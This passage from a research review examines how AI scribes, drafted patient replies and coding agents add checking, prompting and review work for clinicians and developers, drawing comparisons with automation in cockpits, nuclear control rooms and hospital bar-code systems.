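*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, all published from 2023 to 2025. In tests with real patients, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did almost always had to edit them. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Today's models may write drafts that need fewer corrections, but clinicians would still have to read each draft to know whether it needs any.

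### How clinicians changed their strategies

Clinicians who use AI scribes have started talking differently during visits. If a patient points to a rash, the clinician might say it is on the right arm so the recording includes the location. Some of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed described each step of an examination aloud or used the standard phrases they wanted in the note. Others ended the visit by going through the plan for each problem.

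This is task tailoring, and it moves some of the work of writing the note into the consultation. A spoken summary may help the patient as well as the scribe. But Guo and colleagues point out that using more medical terms to improve the note could confuse patients, especially those with limited English. The clinician also has to think about the recording while listening to the patient.

Clinicians can also limit what they have to check by using only the sections of the draft they trust. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found large differences in how much clinicians edited. Twenty-eight (13.5%) changed so much that they had probably restructured whole drafts, while four accepted theirs almost unchanged. The amount of editing can't show whether those four had excellent drafts or checked too little.

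A clinician could leave several drafts until the end of the day and edit them all then. This would avoid interruptions between patients, but the clinician would be checking each draft against an older memory of the visit. The interviews do not show whether clinicians commonly do this.

Specialists often found the drafts too generic. One told Guo and colleagues that they sounded as if an internist had written them. A psychiatry clinician called the assessment and plan "severely lacking", because the work depends on what patients mean as well as what they say. Rheumatologists found that the drafts left out details such as how active a disease was.

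The time savings that Rotenstein and colleagues measured fit these complaints. Scribes were associated with 26.9 fewer minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours in primary care, 12.5 fewer in medical specialties and 7.0 fewer in surgical ones. Drafted replies also suited some departments better than others. Neurologists at the Dutch hospital started from the draft for 95% of messages and oncologists for 21%, although the tool used the same instructions for every specialty.

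Emergency doctors were also selective about using AI scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a department where doctors used a scribe for 11.2% of patients. A tenth of the users accounted for 70.5% of that use. Doctors tended to use the scribe for patients who were less seriously ill and did not need an interpreter. Documentation took 28% less time with the scribe, but those notes may have been the easiest to write.

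There is much less evidence about experience. Physicians still in training (residents) saved the most time in Rotenstein's study, at 94.4 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 13.3 for fully qualified physicians. But only 37 residents had a scribe, and they had been spending far more time on documentation to begin with. The researchers did not compare clinicians by years in practice.

In Singapore, Tan's nine participants spent less time on documentation with the scribe, even though they had practised for an average of 20.8 years. Each had set up their own instructions for the software, a kind of tailoring that many of the Californian clinicians wanted. The study was too small to show whether those instructions were the reason for the reduction.

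### Less time or less effort

The results may be mixed because checking a draft uses up the time saved by not typing. The message studies support this directly, because they timed the stages separately and found that reading took longer. A short reply takes just over a minute to write, so even 20 seconds spent on a draft is a large share of the possible saving. As with the helicopter autopilot, the aid has to save a lot of work to make up for the time needed to start using it.

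Visit notes are longer than messages, so an AI scribe can save more typing. Because time in notes should already include most of the reading and editing that clinicians do there, the 20 minutes a day saved in Wisconsin is probably the net saving after checking. Checking can therefore reduce the benefit of a scribe without eliminating it.

AI scribes seem to leave physicians with more work on notes than human scribes do. The emergency medicine review describes a pilot study of 710 patient visits in which physicians spent 4.3 minutes in an adult patient's note with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. They also wrote more of the note themselves when they used the AI. A human scribe can do some of the editing before the physician sees the note, but the study does not separate the effect of that editing from other differences between the two groups of visits.

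The other explanation is that the tools mainly make the work less tiring. The best evidence comes from physicians at UCLA who used DAX. They reported a lower task load and less work exhaustion than the control group, although their time in notes did not change significantly. Nabla users saved more time than DAX users but did not report more relief. If relief came only from saving time, they should have reported more.

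This evidence has limits. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and those who were pleased to get one may have answered the surveys more favorably. The trial may also have been too small to detect a time saving from DAX, since its results are compatible with a saving of up to 9.4%. In Wisconsin, clinicians reported relief and also saved time, so that trial can't show whether the relief came from the time saved or from something else. The effects on well-being there did not clearly change over time, which is some evidence that they weren't just brief enthusiasm.

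Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of Rotenstein's study, also says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the modest time savings are unlikely to account fully for the lower burnout found in earlier research. Being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard is another plausible reason, and the Singapore observers measured that change. But they did not measure whether the clinicians who made more eye contact also felt less tired.

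The two explanations can both be true, since reading a draft may take as long as writing a reply and still be easier. To separate them, researchers would need to time reading, correcting and writing within the same visits, and ask clinicians how much effort each took. They would also need to count the errors left in signed notes, because a clinician who barely reads the drafts would save time and feel less burdened, while the record would still show that someone had reviewed them. Scanning a copied wristband code similarly records a check that no nurse made.

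## AI coding assistants and agents in software development

Programmers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, whereas clinicians check an AI-drafted note largely from memory. But code can pass every test and still be insecure, hard to change later or wrong in a case nobody thought to test. Programmers who use AI therefore have to explain what they want and then read code they did not write.

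These added tasks have changed as the tools have changed. Early coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, launched in 2022, mostly suggested the next few lines while the programmer typed. A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, takes a written request, edits files, runs commands and returns a finished change.

### Old problems in a new tool

In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) argue that people who use generative AI face difficulties that pilots and plant operators faced decades earlier. They compared human factors research with studies of people using generative AI, mostly programmers, and found four shared problems. People move from producing work to evaluating it, the tool rearranges their workflow in unhelpful ways, its suggestions interrupt them, and it makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.

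The changes to workflow most closely resemble what happened in cockpits and operating rooms. Simkute and colleagues describe two new tasks, prompting and adapting the output, and two losses, feedback and the familiar order of work. The programmer studies they cite mostly concern Copilot in its first years, so they don't reflect the current quality of its suggestions.

Prompting means writing instructions for the AI. In a 2023 study by Barke, James and Polikarpova, programmers did this through code comments, which are normally notes for other programmers. They wrote and rewrote detailed comments to give Copilot more information, then spent additional time deleting them.

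Adapting output means turning a suggestion into usable code. Prather and colleagues watched novice programmers spend a long time steering Copilot towards useful code, which the researchers called "shepherding". Some novices accepted suggestions and then deleted them unchanged. Others kept adjusting them without writing any code of their own.

Programmers often prefer to decide how a program will fit together before they write its parts. An AI coding assistant disrupts that order when it produces code too early. Barke et al. found that long suggestions pushed participants into writing code before they had a high-level design.

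Programmers who used Copilot lost the feedback that came from discussion around a piece of code. Participants in a study by Vaithilingam and colleagues compared Copilot with Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Stack Overflow answers came with explanations, objections and alternative solutions, but Copilot supplied only the code. Programmers can ask today's conversational agents for reasons and alternatives, so this feedback is easier to recover than the smell of the pulp was for paper mill operators, though programmers have to remember to ask.

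Interruptions affected experts too. One experienced programmer in Barke et al.'s study already knew what to write but stopped to check whether Copilot's suggestion was better. Experienced programmers eventually learned to dismiss long suggestions, and some people turned suggestions off. Dismissing a suggestion takes a keypress, but the programmer may already have lost their train of thought.

Simkute and colleagues equate the last of their four problems with clumsy automation. The two ideas overlap, but clumsy automation adds work when the operator is already busy. A coding tool can handle simple code well and complex code badly without doing that.

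### Checking the older evidence

The preprint of *Ironies of Generative AI* states that operators struggle to adapt their strategies when automation introduces new tasks and disrupts a familiar workflow. As evidence, it cites a 2006 essay by Klein, Moon and Hoffman, *Making Sense of Sensemaking 1*, which discusses different views of how people make sense of events. The essay does not support the claim because it reports no study of operators with added tasks.

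Two nearby citations also look like mistakes. The preprint cites a 1998 paper by Cork, Detmer and Friedman for its description of physicians who rearranged patient monitors and, where they could not, changed their own tasks. That paper is about a questionnaire on how doctors use computers and what they think of them. The description closely matches Cook and Woods's study of anaesthetists, which appears two entries earlier in the reference list. The preprint also cites a 1986 paper on learning to control industrial processes for its claim that pilots missed failures because automation had removed vibrations and smells.

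Simkute and colleagues published a journal version in October 2024, and its references may differ from the preprint's.

The claim that operators struggle to adapt their strategies has better support from anaesthesia and aviation than from software development. Anaesthetists worked hard to make a new monitor resemble their old instruments, and some airline pilots were still forgetting to return to route mode after a year in the 757, though most of the pilots felt comfortable within six months. "Struggle to adapt" fairly describes the early period and tasks that arrive at bad moments, but it is too strong as a general rule. Evidence about pilots and anaesthetists also cannot show how much programmers gain or lose by using AI.

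### The 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this in a randomised trial of AI tools from February to June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers with moderate AI experience completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years.

The developers listed real tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The study therefore compared similar tasks done by the same people, which removes many of the differences between those who choose to use AI and those who don't. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

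The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often had to write the code anyway after prompting, waiting and reviewing.

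The developers' long experience with their projects probably made it harder for the AI to save them time. A developer who has worked on a project for five years often knows which file to open and which change would break something else. The AI had to infer this from the code, or the developer had to explain it. A newcomer to the same project would have had less to explain and would have benefited more from the AI.

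The developers misjudged how much time they saved, as did clinicians who reported larger savings than those measured from logs. Prompting may be less tiring than writing code, and developers may not count waiting for an answer as work. The trial did not establish which explanation was right, but it did show that developers' own estimates are a poor measure of the time they save.

### Whether the slowdown still holds

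METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the experiment's data don't reliably show AI's effect, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The experiment included 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The table converts METR's percentages into the time needed for a task that would take 60 minutes without AI.

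| | Time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast, early 2025 | 46 minutes | |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 71 minutes | 61 to 83 |
| Measured in the second experiment, returning developers | 49 minutes | 37 to 65 |
| Measured in the second experiment, new developers | 58 minutes | 51 to 65 |

Both of the later ranges include 60 minutes, so on their own they are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than measured, because some people and tasks were missing from the data. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

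Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but only two with AI. AI would reduce the total workload from 56 hours to 20. But if the developer submits only the first eight tasks to the experiment, the recorded time will be 16 hours either way, and AI will appear to make no difference.

One developer told METR about avoiding this sort of task. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. A third finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

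Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to measure. If a developer spends 10 minutes writing a request, the agent works for 40 minutes, and the developer reviews the result for 15, the task takes 65 minutes from start to finish but only 25 minutes of the developer's time. If the developer worked on another task while the agent was running, counting all 65 minutes would count the same 40 minutes toward both tasks.

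Some developers also chose different tasks when they had agents, or wrote more tests and documentation for the same task. A comparison of times counts a thoroughly tested change and a hasty one as equal if they took equally long.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided some of these problems. All participants worked on speeding up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and counted only active working hours. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

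Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it does not measure the benefit of AI over working by hand. But even if Opus 4.6 had slowed people down by 19%, as the tools in the first trial did, a 1.8-fold improvement would cut the time to about two thirds of what they would need without AI. This estimate is rough because it combines results from very different tasks. Making a script faster also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can measure whether a change has worked.

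The 2025 slowdown was real for experienced developers using the tools of that time, but it no longer describes experienced developers in general. Later estimates point towards a speedup, the missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most, and the models have improved a great deal since. The size of the speedup remains unclear.

### Handing over a whole task

Developers who use agents still have to prompt and review, but each request covers more work.

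| Added task | With an assistant that suggests code | With an agent that completes tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Write a comment or short prompt | Describe the goal, the limits and how to tell when the work is done |
| Delegating | Decide whether to accept a suggestion | Decide which tasks to hand over and what the agent may change |
| Supervising | Wait a few seconds | Follow one or more runs, answer questions, stop a run that has gone wrong |
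| Reviewing | Read the suggested lines | Read changes across many files and check that the tests are adequate |

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. A developer working by hand reproduces the fault, follows the code from the payment button to the bank, finds the cause and fixes it. By then, the developer knows that part of the program well and has probably noticed what else depends on it.

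An agent asked to fix a double-charging fault might return after 40 minutes with changes to nine files and a set of passing tests. The developer must then check whether the agent removed the cause or only blocked the second charge in the case it tested, and whether the change broke refunds. These checks require much of the understanding that the developer would have gained by fixing the fault by hand, and must now acquire as a separate task.

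People are giving coding agents larger tasks, and more of them at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed how people used Codex in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

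OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. This measures running time, so it does not mean that the agents did three times as much useful work as people.

The agents still needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A developer who leaves an agent alone with such a task may return to find that it needed help in the first hour.

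Review time limits how many agents one person can use. Suppose an agent works alone for 30 minutes, and then a developer reviews its work for 10 minutes. The developer can keep four agents busy, because four 10-minute reviews fill the 40-minute cycle. If each review takes 30 minutes instead, the limit falls to two agents.

A better agent raises the number of agents a developer can keep busy only if review time grows more slowly than the time the agent can work alone. If an agent can work alone for three hours but its larger change takes an hour to review, the developer can again keep four busy. This calculation leaves out the time the developer needs to remember what each agent was doing, and it assumes that no two agents need attention at the same time.

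### Which tasks agents complete

Developers can more easily choose what to hand over if they know where agents tend to fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to the September post, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the agents' strength at watching tests with their weakness at writing core code.

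A researcher who gives ten tasks to an agent with a 46% success rate can expect four or five good results, but needs to check all ten to find out which they are. Checking is quick if the task has a clear test, such as whether a script runs faster. It takes much longer if the only way to judge the result is to read the code.

Even the 79% success rate leaves about one failure in five, and some failures are hard to see. Faulty code can crash or fail a test, but if an agent overlooks a problem in a training run, the researcher may see nothing to correct, just as a clinician may not notice a symptom missing from a drafted note.

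OpenAI's September post also describes work that agents removed. Several teams had held regular sessions to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions and used the time to improve other systems. Requests in a main technical support channel fell too. This saves both sides time, though the teams may now hear less about which problems keep coming up.

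### More code to review

When agents produce code faster than people can read it, reviewers can become the bottleneck. DeepTech深科技's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an MIT study of 100,000 developers in which the amount of code grew 17-fold while the amount of software grew by only about 30%.

By those figures, there was about 13 times as much code per unit of software as before. Some of the extra code may be unnecessarily long, and some may never have reached users. The increase is consistent with the idea that review and testing limit the benefits of faster coding, but it does not show how many hours people spent reviewing or testing.

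Time saved on writing code can also turn into more work. Manufacturing Business Technology's *AI Reshapes Work* describes an eight-month field study by Berkeley's Haas business school at an American technology company with 200 employees. People who used generative AI took on more work, worked across a wider range of hours and juggled more tasks at once.

A developer with a spare hour can start another agent, which will later produce another change to review. This differs from the cockpit, where a better computer does not increase the number of flights. Some of the added workload therefore comes from how developers or their managers choose to use the time that AI saves. It can still leave a developer with too many changes to read carefully.

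Checking AI's work once at the end, instead of between steps, can reduce the amount of checking. Shahidi, whose research MIT Sloan describes, points out that removing repeated oversight can matter more than small differences in how well AI does each step. For example, if AI is slightly worse than a person at the third step of a five-step job, a person could do that step, but they would have to check the first two steps beforehand and hand the job back to AI afterward. If AI does all five steps, a person only has to check the work once, at the end.

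Leaving review until an agent has finished saves time only if the final check is good enough. A mistake in an early step can shape everything that follows, and the reviewer then has to find it in a much larger piece of work. Developers face the same choice when they decide whether to ask an agent for a plan before it starts. Reading the plan interrupts them, but it may save them from reviewing hundreds of lines of code based on a misunderstanding.

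### How developers have adapted

Developers have used both system tailoring and task tailoring. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used "skills", which are shared instructions for complex workflows. For example, a team could write down how it tests payment code so that nobody has to explain it in every request. Like a saved screen layout on a patient monitor, such instructions take some work to set up but can then save time on every use.

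Task tailoring was more prominent with the early assistants. In the study by Barke and her co-authors, the most successful Copilot users divided their work into "microtasks" small enough for the tool to handle. Copilot could not help them divide a problem well, which was often the hard part. They got code faster by taking on more of the planning.

Developers who used agents told METR that they chose tasks that suited the AI and worked on something else while it ran. Switching tasks is sensible during a long run, but the developer then has to keep two unfinished problems in mind. Pilots and anaesthetists could not switch in this way, because they had to keep attending to the aircraft or the patient while the computer finished.

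### Where the comparison with older automation holds

*Humans in the Loop* (2026), a report from MIT, supports the main part of the comparison. It describes professional and technical workers who oversee and analyse a process instead of carrying it out. Airline pilots, manufacturing technicians and utility operators have long worked this way, though it may be new to people in law or healthcare. In software, too, people who supervise work they haven't done themselves have to understand it well enough to notice a mistake.

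Clumsy automation is a smaller problem in ordinary programming than in the cockpit. The added work is usually less urgent, since a finished code change can wait until the next morning, while a plane keeps moving as its crew type. Developers can also try a change on a separate copy of the program and discard it if it fails. Clumsy automation could still matter when a website is down and a developer has to check an agent's proposed repair while customers wait.

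Coding agents also make errors much more often than most older automation. Bainbridge's plant operators had to stay alert for faults that rarely happened, while a developer whose agents fail at half of their longer tasks gets plenty of practice at finding mistakes. As agents improve, developers will get less of that practice, and reviewing agents' work may become more like the monitoring Bainbridge described.

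In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's paper to AI agents in office work and asks whether doing so compares "apples and oranges". The comparison is sound for the need to supervise automation, but it is weakest where it assumes that people have years to get used to a device.

### Strategies that go out of date

The Continental pilots spent more than a year learning essentially the same aircraft, so a habit that worked in their third month still worked in their twelfth. Developers' tools have changed faster. The developers in METR's first trial mostly used an AI code editor in early 2025, and by the end of that year agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become widespread among open-source developers.

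A sensible rule for delegating tasks to agents can become wrong within months. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so a researcher could reasonably have decided to do most of them by hand. By October, the success rate had doubled, and a researcher still following that rule would have been doing many tasks by hand that an agent could have finished.

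Developers may also find it hard to tell when to change a rule. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If an organisation that specialises in testing models has this difficulty, a developer judging from a few failures months ago will probably have it too.

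When tools change quickly, learning a new method may not be worth the time, because a developer may not use it often enough before the next tool replaces it. Dividing work into microtasks was a good strategy for Copilot in 2023. A developer who still does this with an agent that can handle a day's work will write and check many unnecessary small requests.

Some developers don't lose out when a new tool makes an old strategy obsolete. The new tool may take less skill to use, and developers who never learned the old strategy have nothing to unlearn. Constantly trying new tools takes time, and a developer who waits a year can skip several of them. But that developer also misses out on the time the tools would have saved, which may be large for some tasks.

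A developer who understands why a payment system must never charge twice for the same purchase can explain this to any agent and design a test for it. That understanding is more likely to remain useful than knowing which wording made a particular model behave well.

Shared instructions can also remain in place after the problem they solved is gone. A team might tell every agent to change only one file at a time because an earlier model handled larger changes poorly. A newer model may not need the rule, but following it will still slow the work down. A developer who joins later may not know why the rule is there or whether it is safe to remove, like a technician who finds a sham module plugged into a patient monitor.

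## Design recommendations and the evidence that they work

Researchers who study how automation disrupts work usually recommend ways to prevent the disruption. Most of their recommendations come from watching something go wrong, and few people have tested whether they work. The NRC team found little research comparing designs for interface management, except on a few topics such as menus. Patterson and colleagues proposed many changes to the VA's bar-code software but did not test them.

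### Removing added tasks or moving them

The simplest way to stop an added task from competing with the primary task is to remove it. The NRC team recommended that designers minimise interface management, especially in busy periods. For instance, when a pump sets off an alarm, the screen could show an icon that opens the display for that pump. The operator no longer has to search for the display but still decides when to open it, so it doesn't suddenly cover another one.

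The team also wanted designers to plan for operators skipping interface management altogether. It is risky to put a reading that matters in an emergency on a page the operator has to open, however few clicks that takes.

VA nurses had to type a reason when they gave a medicine outside a set period, generally from 30 minutes before to 60 minutes after the scheduled time. If a patient missed several medicines while away from the ward, the nurse typed the same reason for each. Patterson and colleagues suggested letting nurses enter the reason once for all the missed medicines or accept a default. They also suggested widening the period or no longer asking for a reason. A default saves typing but could make the record less reliable, because a nurse who had forgotten a dose might accept "patient off the ward" as the quickest answer.

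Patterson's team also proposed that nurses scan the wristband after preparing the medicines. Nurses could then prepare medicines away from the bed without copying the patient's bar code, and the identity check would come just before the patient took them. But the VA software used the wristband scan to open the patient's list. The software would need another way to open the list, and the final scan would have to compare the wristband with the medicines on the cart to keep a nurse from giving one patient's medicines to another.

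The best evidence that removing tasks helps operators comes from the Beznau nuclear plant, where crews said their workload fell once a computer collected the readings that supervisors used to request aloud.

Simkute and colleagues propose that coding assistants could time their suggestions better, by holding back long ones while a programmer is writing quickly or by giving a brief warning first. They cite an experiment by Andrews and colleagues in which people who got a warning before an interruption returned to their main task faster. The experiment did not involve a coding assistant, and a warning also gives the programmer one more thing to notice.

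Even when automation removes a task, the operator may not have less to do. In *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, Woods (2002) proposes a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations use any improvement to get more or faster work. Woods quotes a review of the Gulf War, which found that commanders took equipment meant to ease operators' burden and used it to demand more from them. A hospital that automates paperwork and then gives each nurse another patient should not expect workload to fall. The automation may still be worthwhile, but a survey of workload alone would not measure the benefit.

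### Keeping information in fixed places

The NRC team recommended giving operators enough screens to keep some of them on a single display, such as an overview of the plant or a graph of an important reading. This was meant to restore some of the fixed places that operators had on the old panels.

Designers often choose the number of screens before they know what the screens will show. The NRC team wanted them to start with what operators need to see at once when the plant is busiest, including displays that colleagues can share. If a leak requires an operator to watch six displays and each screen holds two, the console needs three screens, even if one would be enough on a normal day.

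Extra screens cost money, need maintenance and take up space, which is a serious constraint in aircraft and spacecraft. The team thought that in most control rooms these drawbacks might matter less than the time operators lose switching displays and the information they miss when they don't switch.

Operators who have both kinds of display often turn to the fixed ones in difficult situations. This suggests they prefer fixed displays but doesn't show that they perform better with them. Hsu and Shen's experiment comes closer to testing performance. Engineers made less accurate decisions with overlapping windows, which supports showing information at the same time, but the experiment did not test whether each item should always stay in the same place.

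To help operators find displays that are still out of sight, the NRC team suggested landmarks that show where a page belongs, links between related pages and a list of recently opened displays. These aids shorten the search but don't eliminate it.

### Building displays around tasks

Most computerised control rooms have separate displays for each of the plant's systems. That arrangement suited the old panels, where an operator could look from one system to the next. But many routine tasks involve several systems, so an operator with only a few screens may have to switch back and forth between the same pages, a problem known as "display thrashing".

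The NRC team suggested displays that gather the information for one task, for example by following the steps of an emergency procedure. For a burst steam generator tube, one page could show the reactor's pressure and water level beside the readings for each steam generator, so the operator would not have to choose between watching the reactor and finding the damaged generator.

A page like this can look crowded. The NRC team cites work by Roth, Lin and colleagues, who found that operators can come to like displays that seemed crowded at first, and use them effectively. A plant that chooses displays based on operators' first impressions may therefore reject some that would work well.

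Task displays help only with tasks designers have foreseen. They could mislead an operator who has misdiagnosed a fault, because the page for the wrong fault may leave out the readings that would reveal the mistake. The NRC team recommended keeping displays of the plant's systems and functions for diagnosis and unplanned events.

### Ecological displays for unexpected events

Ecological displays show the physical constraints of a process, which helps operators deal with events that nobody planned for. For example, water flowing into a tank must either flow out or raise the level. If 100 kilograms flow in per second, 90 flow out and the level stays the same, then 10 are escaping somewhere. On an ordinary diagram, the operator has to compare three numbers to notice this. An ecological display can draw the flows and the level together so that the mismatch stands out, even if no designer thought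 of that leak.

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays in a full simulator of a working nuclear plant, with six crews of licensed operators from an identical plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the turbine operators.

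The researchers compared the ecological displays with a computerised version of the plant's original panels and an improved version with extra graphics and small graphs of recent readings. After seven hours of training, the crews went through six scenarios. They used each type of display twice, once for a problem that plant procedures covered and once for a problem that the procedures did not cover.

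A plant expert watched the operators and gave them points for actions that experts had agreed on beforehand. The researchers scored the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it. They adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators said the work was.

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Problem covered by procedures | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |
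| Problem not covered by procedures | Ecological displays clearly better | Little difference between displays |

This pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help throughout the unfamiliar problems, so the result after the alarm partly contradicted this prediction. The alarms were the same with every display and may have drawn every operator's attention to the problem once they sounded.

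With six crews, the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit in the other three conditions. The expert scored the operators while watching them, and so presumably knew which displays they had. However, the operators had only a few hours to learn the ecological displays and far more experience with the plant's original design, which should have put the ecological displays at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that ecological displays can help operators monitor for unanticipated events, but it provides no evidence that they help with the rest of the job.

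Early signs of trouble help only operators who look for them, so ecological displays would probably do little for those who wait for an alarm before acting, as some did at the chemical plants.

Simkute and colleagues suggest using the same approach for generative AI, for example by showing how suggested code affects other parts of a program. A power plant's constraints come from physics, but somebody has to state the constraints on software, such as a rule that a shop never refunds more than the customer paid. The nuclear test is therefore weak evidence that ecological displays would help programmers.

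### Showing what the automation is doing and will do

If automation can change what it is doing without a clear signal, the operator has to keep checking it. Lee and Seppelt recommend giving operators more feedback, where possible through a sense they aren't already using. In one test they describe, pilots who felt a vibration on the wrist noticed every change of cockpit mode, while pilots with visual alerts noticed 83%. The vibrations did not interfere with the pilots' visual tasks.

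A vibration can signal a change, but the pilot still has to look at a display to find out what has changed. Seppelt and Lee designed a more detailed signal for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. Their display, at the edge of the driver's view, shows the gap to the car ahead, how quickly that gap is closing, and the limits of what the system can handle. Drivers with this display noticed failures sooner than drivers with the standard one and made better choices about when to use the system.

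Operators also need to see what is about to happen. Lee and Seppelt describe airspeed indicators that show the target speed and acceleration alongside the current speed, so a pilot can see where the speed is heading without calculating it.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. In one, nuclear operators supervised automation better when they could see which parts of it were running, how these worked and how they affected each other. In another, Bartlett and McCarley reported that changing the format of an automated aid's cues had no effect on how much people depended on the aid. The two results are compatible because a new format doesn't necessarily give people new information.

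For bar-code scanning, Patterson and colleagues proposed two ways to stop medicines from disappearing from the nurse's list unnoticed. The software could prompt the nurse before removing a medicine, or it could leave the medicine on the list in grey and let the nurse restore it. The prompt is safer if the nurse reads it, but it adds a task every time, whereas greying out a medicine adds work only when the nurse wants it back. The team also suggested a ward-wide summary that would show doctors and nurses new, urgent and cancelled orders at a glance, as coloured markers on paper charts had done.

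Simkute and colleagues recommend that coding assistants show which files and comments they used, mark the less certain parts of a suggestion and produce tests for the code. But these features all give the programmer more to read. Simkute and colleagues cite a study by Weisz and colleagues in which people who saw several AI translations of the same code reported more frustration and mental demand.

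The 2025 and 2026 trials of AI scribes and coding tools don't show which kinds of feedback help, because none changed only the interface while keeping the AI the same.

### Permitting departures from the routine

Patterson and colleagues recommended adding features that make common types of unusual orders easier to handle. For example, a doctor might prescribe a steroid at 60 mg, reduce it by 10 mg every second day down to 10 mg, and finish with two days at 5 mg. A special order form could take the starting dose and the steps, then create the 14 daily orders that a pharmacist would otherwise have to enter.

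The team recommended general tools, such as an undo command and free-text notes, for unforeseen exceptions. Nurses could use a note to record a medicine that had not yet appeared on the screen, which would have helped the nurse who treated a patient with chest pain. But the computer can't check a note against a bar code, so a special form is better for frequent exceptions.

Managers also have to let operators depart from the schedule when other tasks matter more. Patterson's team advised hospitals to make clear that preventing falls, for example, matters more than punctuality, and to restrict access to data on each nurse's timing.

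A power cut forces all staff to depart from the routine at the same time. Some VA hospitals printed medication records every few hours, and some saved hourly summaries on separate computers with emergency power. Others kept a full paper record alongside the computer, so nurses had two records to maintain. Conflicts between paper and computer data were the second most common theme in the 67 interactions Patterson's team analysed. A printed copy that nurses use only in an outage adds much less work, although it may be a few hours out of date.

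### The conflict over customisation

Letting operators adapt a system can preserve strategies they have practised for years, but adapting it takes work. Randell (2003), in *User customisation of medical devices*, reports that the anaesthetists in Cook and Woods's study needed 16 to 30 menu actions to set up their preferred blood pressure graph in the morning. At two seconds per action, that added about 30 to 60 seconds of work when they were already busy.

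Randell spent 12 weeks watching nurses in three Scottish intensive care units. The nurses stuck instructions to devices and rewrote manuals in plainer language. When a portable monitor switched off while they were moving a patient, they learned to restart it by removing and reinserting the battery. The battery needed replacing after 50 uses, but nobody had time to count them. The nurses regarded this work as part of the job.

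One adaptation led to an incident. A machine that filtered patients' blood could also deliver heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, but nurses could not change the rate once delivery had started. So they gave the heparin through a separate syringe pump. After several months, a patient received the whole syringe at once but was not harmed. The manufacturer told the nurses to deliver the drug through the machine. The nurses still needed to change the rate, so they instead chose another type of pump that could withstand more pressure.

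Forbidding the syringe pump would not have removed that need. Randell suggests letting nurses change the rate on the machine itself, within safe limits. This would be customisation too, but the manufacturer could test it. However, more options give nurses more to learn, and regulators would find it harder to certify a device that hospitals can set up in many ways.

Customisation of alarm limits already works like this. Nurses in the three units adjusted the limits at the start of a shift to suit the patient and their own experience. Colleagues could see the settings on a central computer and noticed when someone's alarm kept sounding. Experienced nurses advised newer ones on suitable limits. Randell described this supervision but did not measure whether it prevented mistakes.

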